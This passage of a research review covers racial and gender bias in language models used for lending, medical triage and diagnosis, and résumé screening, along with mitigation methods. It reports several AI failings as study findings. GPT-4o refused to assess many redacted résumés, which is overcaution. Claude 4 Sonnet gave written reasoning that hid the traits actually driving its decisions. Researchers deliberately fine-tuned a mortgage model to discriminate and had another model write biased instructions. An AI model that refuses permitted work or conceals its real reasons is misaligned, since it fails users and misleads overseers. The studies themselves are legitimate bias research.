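These results are encouraging, but they do not show that newer models would pass the mortgage experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran used names and did not ask for interest rates. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, names had only a small effect on approvals, and rate gaps appeared even in models that approved everyone equally. Twelve files also cover few of the situations a lender meets.

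Some bias may be too weak to turn an approval into a denial, so *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) recorded both a model's final decision on a mortgage and how strongly the model favored approval over denial. None of these experiments tested small-business loans.

### How closely the models matched real lenders

An early draft of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo's approval decisions matched those of real lenders 92.3% of the time when it was not given the applicant's race. A model that approved everybody would have done about as well, because the lenders had approved 92% of the applications. GPT-4 Turbo identified only 34% of the applications that lenders had denied. It was also given invented credit scores, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

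The August 2025 version replaced this test with a better one. The researchers matched 1,000 mortgages to records containing the borrowers' real credit scores and asked the model to set interest rates without telling it their race. Its rates rose clearly with the risk premiums that lenders had charged. They were also better than those premiums at predicting which borrowers would fall at least 30 days behind on their payments. But once the researchers accounted for credit scores, the model's rates added no significant information. Because every loan in this sample had been approved, the test does not measure whether the model would reject the right people.

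The same version added the tests with names and cities. It also replaced the 120-point figure for GPT-4 Turbo in the draft's introduction with the 52-point average across models. Bowen and colleagues used the 120-point figure again in their January 2026 slides, so readers may still see it without the lower average.

When the researchers told the model each borrower's race, it charged Black borrowers more, even after adjusting for risk. Bowen and colleagues argue that this would not maximise profit, because Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. The evidence for equal risk is weak. The estimated difference was 1 percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points, a wide range given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

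*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that applicants' measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials by real lenders, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Other risk factors explained at least some of the rest. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times larger than those 1 to 2 points when applications stated race, and about the same size when they signaled it through names. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that automated underwriting, the conventional software many lenders already use, was associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost.

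### Where language models enter credit decisions

Most credit decisions still rest on conventional scoring models. Both Cook and Kazinnik and Bowen and colleagues say that their experiments do not represent normal practice, and that lenders are unlikely to let an off-the-shelf language model approve mortgages. The experiments show what could happen if a lender did so without checks. They are much weaker evidence about the tasks that lenders are more likely to give these models, each of which needs its own paired test:

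| Task | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading payslips and bank statements | The name and address on identical documents | Errors in income and debts, and how often the system asks for more proof |
| Answering customers' questions | The customer's name, location or dialect | Which loans and rates the answer mentions, and whether it encourages an application |
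| Summarising a file for an underwriter | The name and address in the file | Which facts the summary omits, and what the underwriter then decides |
| Drafting reasons for a denial | The name and address in the file | How specific the reasons are, and whether the file supports them |

An error in the first task can change a decision that a conventional model makes later. Suppose an applicant earns $6,000 a month, including $600 of regular overtime, and pays $2,400 towards debts, which is 40% of income. If the language model overlooks the overtime, the figure rises to 44%, and a lender with a limit of 43% will reject the application. If such errors are more common for one racial group, the scoring model will produce a racial gap even though its formula treats everyone alike.

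Summaries are the hardest to test because their effect depends on the reader. A tester could have the model summarize the same file under different applicant names, show each underwriter one version, and compare their decisions. None of the lending experiments described here included a human underwriter.

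## What tests of medical models have found

In hiring and lending, an answer that changes when only the applicant's race or sex changes is suspect. In medicine, the right answer can depend on a patient's age, sex or ancestry, because these can affect which illnesses are likely and which treatments are safe. Testers therefore need a clinical standard, such as a guideline or an expert's answer written in advance, to decide when the answers should differ.

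### When a difference is justified

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested diagnosis using cases in which the list of likely illnesses should be the same for every group. They left out lower abdominal pain because a model that suggested the same diagnoses for a woman and a man would endanger one of them. If a 25-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain low in the abdomen, the doctor has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, and should order a pregnancy test. If the patient is a man, the doctor should check for a twisted testicle.

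One of those cases was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, for whom the expert's top diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked it first every time for white patients, but 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for Hispanic and Asian men. The rest of the time, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. The symptoms were identical, and nothing in the expert's answer justified the difference.

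Some infections are more common in some groups, which can justify a different answer from the model, but only if the gap is large enough to change what the doctor should do. Suppose an illness explains a set of symptoms in 6% of patients in one group and 2% in another. Both groups should get a cheap blood test that is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1%, but if the only test is a risky biopsy, worthwhile above 5%, only the first group should get it. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not consistently identify a disease better in the groups where it was more common, so prevalence does not explain the overall pattern.

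### How a prediction of cost hid illness

The best-known case of bias in medical software predates today's language models. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a conventional predictive model that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

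The model did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they faced more barriers to getting care. The model therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were, even when it predicted their costs accurately.

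A paired test would have missed this bias because changing a patient's race could not change the score. A group comparison based on cost would also have missed it, because the model was well calibrated for predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with measures of illness, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

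The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, using illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, information no real model would have. When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic illness. Changing only the target nearly doubled the share, though the improvement was smaller than in the simulation.

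A hospital would make a similar mistake if it judged a language model's choice of patients for follow-up calls by which patients had received calls in the past.

### GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment plans

Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex, and repeated every prompt 25 times. In seven cases, changing the patient's race or sex significantly changed how highly the model ranked the correct diagnosis. Across the 19 cases, the model recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, for 34% of Black patients and 43% of white patients.

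In a separate heart case, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men. Its bias differed from that of cardiologists who had judged the same case in an earlier study. The cardiologists showed no significant gap for the stress test but favoured men for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

Some of the other differences would matter less to a patient. In a case of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), GPT-4 ranked panic disorder about one place higher for women than for men, but it ranked the clot first for nearly everyone and panic disorder only seventh or eighth. The model didn't always follow stereotypes. When it rated from 1 to 5 whether a patient was exaggerating their pain, it gave white men 3.84 and Black women 2.24. No group did worse in every case, so an average over all the cases could have hidden large gaps in individual ones.

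The researchers also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, and it described a Black patient 97% of the time. Docking, Li and colleagues repeated this test with two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). In 14 of 18 conditions, at least one racial group's share of o3-mini's invented patients differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points. The same was true in 16 conditions for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4.

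This result is weak evidence about how a model would treat real patients. Someone who asks for one example of a disease may well want a typical patient, and a model that always describes the most typical patient will exaggerate any real difference between groups. The result matters more for medical schools that use models to write teaching cases and researchers who use them to write test cases.

### The study of 1,000 emergency cases

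Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), and expanded it before publishing it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The published version covered nine models and 1,000 emergency department cases, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement by Mount Sinai, the medical school behind the study. The researchers presented each case with 32 patient backgrounds, covering traits such as race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The 2024 draft used 500 cases and 23 backgrounds, plus a version with no background stated, and collected 432,000 answers.

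The table gives the directions reported for the published study and the gap sizes from the draft. The gap is the average difference between each group and the version with no background, ignoring direction, on a scale from 0 to 100. "LGBTQIA+" covers lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients and other sexual and gender minorities.

| Decision | Direction in the published study | Gap in the draft, from lowest to highest model |
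|---|---|---|
| Triage | Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often urgent | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Tests | High-income patients more often sent for CT or MRI, low-income patients more often given no further tests | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Treatment | Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often given invasive procedures | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| Mental health | Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often referred for assessment | 2.2 to 25.0 |

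The mental-health gaps are by far the largest. TechTarget reported that, in the published study, models recommended these assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. (A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, wrongly describes this as a comparison with other groups.)

The gaps for the other three decisions are small enough that random variation could explain much of them. In the draft, the researchers did not repeat their prompts to measure this variation, which makes a measure that ignores the direction of a gap positive even when a model has no bias. If a model's triage answer changed in 5% of identical reruns, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.8 points over 500 cases. Some of the differences, though modest, are probably real, because the review reports that the main ones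 in the published study remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

One case in the draft was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. With no background stated, most of the models did not recommend a mental-health assessment, and two doctors who reviewed the case agreed that none was needed. At least five of the nine models changed their answer when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, and also when the patient was described as heterosexual. These models may have been reacting partly to the mention of sexual orientation itself, since a doctor would rarely record it in a note about back pain unless it seemed relevant. A test that compared only gay and heterosexual patients might have found no gap and missed the unnecessary referrals for both.

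The researchers also challenged GPT-4o about 40 mental-health recommendations that had appeared only after they added a patient's background. The model cited the background as a reason for 30 of these, and withdrew 20 of those 30 when challenged. This seems to be the source of the claim in UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's responses. However, a doctor who sees one patient and one recommendation would not know, as the researchers did, which answers to challenge.

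Income and housing are not protected traits under Section 1557, the US law on discrimination in healthcare. A hospital that tests only for bias on protected traits would miss the gap in scans between rich and poor patients and the large effect of homelessness on mental-health referrals.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Omar and another member of the team also worked on a study that found some effects in the opposite direction. For *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and gave 34 versions of each to 12 models. They asked each model five yes-or-no questions about every version, ten times each, and collected 2.04 million answers.

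The models recommended mental-health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than for patients with no stated background, and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients. In the earlier study, homeless patients received more mental-health referrals and low-income patients fewer tests.

The complaint may explain part of the reversal. Anxiety can cause dizziness, so the models may have suggested a referral for many patients with no stated background, leaving more room for the rate to fall. The two studies also used different sets of models. A hospital can't assume that a bias found in one kind of case will run in the same direction in another, and a blanket instruction to refer fewer homeless patients for mental-health assessment could worsen the bias in some cases.

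Other recent studies have also found effects that vary between models:

- *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the patient's race or sex changed some of each model's recommendations, but the largest effect was equivalent to moving fewer than six patients in 100 up or down by one category. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients, and Asian patients a slightly better one.
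- *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 difficult radiology cases. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. With four groups, any one of them would reach four out of ten by chance about a fifth of the time, so this is thin evidence of a consistent disadvantage.
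- *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, rated women as needing less pain medication.

These results suggest that racial gaps in current models are often small when the model receives a full case or an image. They do not show that the gaps are shrinking, because none of these studies tested older and newer models on the same clinical decisions.

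### How raters judge open-ended answers

Most of these tests rely on answers that a computer can count, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", but many medical answers are several paragraphs long. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that bias can appear in the explanation even when the final answer stays the same, for example if the model assumes that a patient will not take their medicine. Finding such assumptions usually requires human judgement.

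Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed a method at Google for testing medical models for bias. They assembled EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 medical questions designed to provoke biased answers, and used part of it to test Google's Med-PaLM 2 model. Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the public checked the answers for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to correct a prejudiced assumption in the question.

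For pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or location, raters answered three questions:

1. Should the ideal answers to the two questions differ?
2. How do the model's actual answers differ?
3. Taken together, do the answers show bias?

The first question is whether a difference in a model's answers is clinically justified. Changing the patient's country may change which tropical disease is the most likely diagnosis, so the answer should change too. But an estimate of kidney function should stay the same when only the patient's race changes, because the currently recommended formulas leave race out.

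The amount of bias found depended heavily on who rated the answers. The next table covers about 240 answers, each rated by at least three people from each group. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Raters | Answers that a majority called biased | All ratings that reported bias | Krippendorff's alpha |
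|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2% | 8% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 8% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Members of the public | 21% | 43% | 0.02 |

Members of the public aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over.

Agreement on which answers were biased was poor in all three groups, although the percentage of matching ratings would hide this. Two physicians who rated the same answer agreed about 87% of the time on whether it was biased. But physicians reported bias in only 8% of ratings, so two physicians choosing at random at that rate would have agreed about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²).

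Raters also struggled to agree on whether the ideal answers should differ. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts, the latter no better than chance. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on raters to decide, case by case, which differences are justified.

The raters also missed some obvious errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that skin thickness differs between Black and white patients, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked that answer as biased. Most raters accepted answers that recommended the outdated, race-adjusted kidney formulas. Checking the answers against a written list of known errors would have caught both.

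Human ratings are useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to list, but they are much less reliable as a score. A hospital that wants to compare two models, or the same model a year apart, should use the same raters, because different raters could change the score. It should also decide in advance whether one rater's vote is enough to count as bias or a majority is needed.

### Whether invented cases exaggerate the harm

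Critics often object that a short invented case makes the patient's background stand out. A real record also contains test results, past visits and a doctor's observations, so a model may rely less on race or income. Tessler and colleagues found smaller gaps when their cases contained clearer diagnostic information, which gives the objection some support. The published study by Omar and colleagues partly avoided the problem. Half of its cases were real, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*, but the researchers still added the backgrounds themselves.

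The best evidence on harm comes from an audit of emergency triage, cited by Young and Matthews, that took patients' outcomes into account. Harmful changes in priority occurred when a patient was described to the model as homeless, older, a frequent visitor, a user of drugs or alcohol, or having a psychiatric history. They did not occur when the description gave the patient's race, language or insurance. So the objection seems partly valid for race but much less so for age or for psychiatric illness, which can count as a disability.

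Invented cases can also understate harm. Real notes may describe patients in hostile terms that a clean invented case leaves out, and Young and Matthews cite another audit in which more stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive care. Invented cases cannot reveal the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, which came from years of unequal spending. Tessler and colleagues found the largest gaps in the cases with the least information, which resemble the first minutes of an emergency visit, when a triage tool would be most useful.

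None of the language-model studies described here measured what doctors did with a biased recommendation, so they don't test the objection that a doctor will catch bad advice. The closest evidence is from the hospital studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, where doctors could consider patients with lower scores for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic illnesses in each band, the share would have been 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any, although enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic a patient used.

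The studies also did not test drafts of consultation notes, chart summaries or replies to patients' messages, which are among the most common uses of language models in hospitals. Zack and colleagues thought summaries would probably be less prone to bias than diagnoses, because the model works from facts it has been given, but they did not test this. A hospital could use the same kind of paired test that a lender would use on file summaries, comparing which symptoms, test results and doubts about the patient's honesty appear in each version.

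## Ways to reduce measured bias

An institution that finds bias can change the text the model reads, the model itself, or how people and software use its answers. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from hiring and mortgages. Hospitals have to be more careful, because hiding a patient's age or sex can also hide a good reason to treat that patient differently.

### Removing names and other proxies

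Redaction software scans each file for names, pronouns and addresses and replaces them with a placeholder before a model reads the file. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored every résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names, and résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. In the four models for which the researchers could compare redacted and unredacted résumés, redaction cut the gap from about 0.14 points to almost zero.

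That result was almost inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the men's and women's versions, and removing it made them identical. The fifth model, GPT-4o, unexpectedly refused to assess 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer who checked only the gap in scores would have missed these refusals.

Real résumés contain many other clues to a candidate's ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups (four ethnicities, two sexes). They tested 18 models on these résumés, and those asked to guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex were almost always right. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but sex became clear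 only as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added. In direct comparisons with a résumé that lacked these details, the best-treated group won about 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the worst-treated one. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women were usually near the bottom.

The researchers chose stereotyped details on purpose, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. But even careful rewriting may not hide an applicant's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that removing identifying details and neutralising gendered wording still left gender recoverable.

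An employer could also delete languages and hobbies, but each deletion may remove something relevant to the job. For example, a candidate for a sales job in Kuala Lumpur would lose the line about speaking Malay.

US lenders have long dealt with proxies for protected traits in conventional credit models. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on or around fair-lending programmes for *The Fair Lending Model*. Lenders typically check whether each variable in a model closely tracks a protected trait and whether it has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. This works when a model has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model reading an applicant's letter has no such list, and any phrase in the letter could act as a proxy.

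### Telling the model not to discriminate

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, and in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, a single sentence eliminated the racial gap in approvals. Instructions have worked much less well in hiring. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and the gap went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. They tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

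In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested four wordings of an instruction to avoid discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In one part of the study, they put different names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked four open models whether each candidate should get an interview. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With the instructions still in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 points. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and instruction.

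The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in the company's description were responsible, but removing them from Meta's description made little difference. Because every version of the prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, the study can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the gaps somewhat, but they did not make the models neutral.

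The mortgage and hiring results can be reconciled by looking at how the tests signalled race or sex. Bowen and colleagues used a short form with race on its own line, which is about the easiest signal for a model to identify and disregard. In a résumé, a name is part of the candidate's identity throughout, and a model may react to it without treating it as information about race or sex. Agarwal and colleagues signalled race through neighbourhoods in their mortgage tests and also found that instructions were unreliable.

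The direction of the bias may also affect whether the instruction works. GPT-4 Turbo disadvantaged Black mortgage applicants, whereas the hiring models favoured women and Black candidates. If a model interprets "avoid bias" as a request to protect groups that have historically faced discrimination, the instruction would shrink the mortgage gap but do little about the hiring gaps. This would explain why the instruction failed in the Japanese study, where the prompt was fairly simple. The models also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

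Some employers ask the model to explain its decision, hoping to make it more careful. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied from model to model. Explanations are also poor evidence of how a model decided. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

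### Fine-tuning on balanced or paired examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. To reduce bias, a developer can include each case twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and give both versions the same correct answer. The name then no longer helps predict the answer. Developers can do something similar with general text, for example by adding a copy of a sentence about a nurse with "her" changed to "his".

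Another approach is to adjust the training data to weaken its link with the protected trait. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested this on decisions based on tables of personal data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on adjusted data reduced three measures of the gap between groups by about 40% in GPT-4o mini and by 39% to 45% in Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning was 11% more accurate than putting a few examples in the prompt. Adjusting the data can reduce that gain, because it weakens patterns that help the model reproduce past decisions.

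The main danger of fine-tuning a model on past decisions is that it may learn the prejudices behind them. If an employer uses its recruiters' choices, balancing the names in the training data will not remove any prejudice against career breaks.

Later training can also undo the improvement. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, deliberately trained a fair mortgage model to reject applicants with Black names. They needed only 500 pairs of applications and less than a dollar's worth of computing. They added 5,888 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original 12 billion and trained only the new ones. A lender would not do this on purpose, but the researchers cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for an unrelated task accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

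### Editing the model's internal activity

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in dozens of successive steps called layers. These numbers are its internal activity. Mathematically, each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait such as race often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks located and neutralised that direction in four steps:

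1. They ran many prompts through the model, some with signals of one group and some with signals of the other, and recorded the activity at each layer.
2. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction of length 1, called u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, called b.
4. When the model read a new résumé, they moved its activity along u to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

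For one trait, the formula for the last step is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activity and v′ is the edited version. The dot product v · u multiplies the matching numbers in v and u and adds the results. It measures how far v lies along the direction u.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers. The average is (6, 8) for résumés with white names and (3, 4) for those with Black names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at 10 and 5 along this direction, and b is 7.5. (The example skips an extra step in which the researchers allowed for how much each number normally varies.)

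Now take one résumé under two names. With the white name, its activity is (10, 5), and v · u is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. This is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the edit gives:

(10, 5) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.5, 3)

With the Black name, the activity is (7, 1), which lies at 5 along u, or 2.5 below the midpoint:

(7, 1) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.5, 3)

Both versions end at the same point, so the rest of the model processes them identically. In a real model, the match is only approximate because names also affect the activity in other directions.

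A simpler method removes the entire component along u, which would move (10, 5) to (4, −3). This much larger shift may be why the method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The midpoint method reduced the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring tests to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The researchers found the directions it edits using a separate set of invented prompts, yet the edit also reduced a preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges. This suggests that it affected more than the model's reaction to particular names.

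The method lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure how well a model judges job candidates, so an employer would have to test that separately. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. It covered only two races and two sexes. In medicine, erasing a patient's sex from the model's internal activity could be as dangerous as deleting it from the chart.

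### Control vectors in mortgage lending

Cook and Kazinnik used a related method in their June 2025 paper on lending. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in using the word "Black" or "white", and extracted the main pattern in the resulting differences. They then added a multiple of this pattern, called a control vector, to the model's activity. They tried multiples from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that produced the smallest gap in interest rates.

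The table shows results for their 197 simulated applicants when the prompt stated race and included full financial details. The gap is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the two rates quoted for the same applicant.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Applicants quoted different rates, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 0.235 | 0.128 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 0.176 | 0.120 | 75 | 55 |
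| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065 | 0.061 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.324 | 0.095 | 31 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.140 | 0.039 | 52 | 19 |

The average reduction across all their tests was about a third. In one test that signalled race through the applicant's university, Mistral's average gap nearly halved, but the number of applicants quoted different rates rose from 58 to 72.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers appear to have chosen each multiple using the same applicants they reported results for. The more serious problem is that they applied the vector to only one race's applications. A lender doing the same would have to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. Karvonen and Marks's edit avoids this by applying the same formula to everyone.

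### Whether hidden bias matters

Tripathy and Buckmann studied what happens inside a model that already treats applicants equally. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which is good evidence of equal treatment on this task.

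Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 units in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it and added it back while the model read applications it had approved under white names. At the highest strength, in the middle layers, nearly all 32 approvals became denials. Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction changed very few decisions. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to change.

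This experiment shows that the model can use the hidden signal, but not that it normally does. The natural difference was about 1% as large as the model's total activity, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. As a check, they repeated the test using differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. Those differences were also smaller to begin with, so they changed the model's activity less.

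A more practical test used a second model to write new instructions for the mortgage model, with the aim of creating a racial gap. The best instructions from four attempts gave these approval rates on new applications:

| What the instructions emphasised | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including the applicant's name | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well the applicant's name and location fit together | 24.4% | 2.8% |
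| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Familiar signs of a stable borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider names, which a competent compliance officer would probably reject. The "professional pedigree" instructions are more worrying because they never mention names or race, and a manager could write something similar without intending to discriminate. With them, the model still approved white applicants twice as often.

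Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine a model's internal activity as well as its decisions. It can reasonably be argued that the hidden signal is not a failure in itself, since decisions are what affect applicants and anti-discrimination law is concerned with how institutions treat people. A model that could not tell names apart would also be worse at ordinary tasks such as translation. If a lender's prompt and model stay fixed, a large paired test of real decisions is much more informative than measuring internal activity. The hidden signal matters mainly because prompts and models change, and a fair result under one prompt may not hold under another.

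### Adjusting scores or cut-offs

An institution can change how it uses the scores without changing the model. In the earlier bell-curve example, a strict cut-off passed 10% of one group and about 7% of the other. The groups' averages differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, so lowering the second group's cut-off by that amount would make both rates 10%.

The effect on accuracy depends on what caused the original difference. If the model underrates equally good candidates in one group, the adjustment improves the selection. If the groups differ in relevant experience, the employer will interview some weaker candidates. Employers rarely have the data to tell which is true.

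In the United States, this remedy also carries the clearest legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, still in force in December 2026, forbids employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lender that set a different cut-off for each race would commit disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

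Changing the cut-off for everybody is safer. If the employer in the example passed half of the higher-scoring group instead of a tenth, the impact ratio would rise from about 0.69 to 0.84, but the employer would have roughly five times as many people to interview.

### Human review

People can correct a biased recommendation only if they notice the bias and are willing to overrule the recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

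Review does very little to reduce measured bias when reviewers accept 90% of a model's answers. Suppose the model recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, and reviewers select 35% of each sex in the 10% of cases they decide themselves. The final selection rates are 39.5% for men and 30.5% for women, so the impact ratio rises only from 0.75 to 0.77.

Reviewers are more likely to correct the model's mistakes if they assess the application before seeing its score and also see a sample of the applicants it rejected. Both take time, which reduces the savings that led the employer to buy the software. The employer can measure whether review works by inserting some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct.

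### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. If both are right about 80% of applicants, one may wrongly reject mostly women while the other spreads its errors evenly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that many equally accurate models usually exist, so a company that makes some effort can almost certainly find one with a smaller disparity than its first attempt.

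In disparate-impact cases, the person suing can win even after a company has justified its model, by pointing to an alternative that would serve the same purpose equally well with less disparity (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024).

For a language model, the search can cover different models, prompts, input fields and common cut-offs. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue for comparing different families of models as well as variations of one. The institution decides in advance how much accuracy it needs, tests every version on the same cases, and picks the one with the smallest disparity among those that qualify. With invented figures:

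| Version | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 81% | 0.74 |
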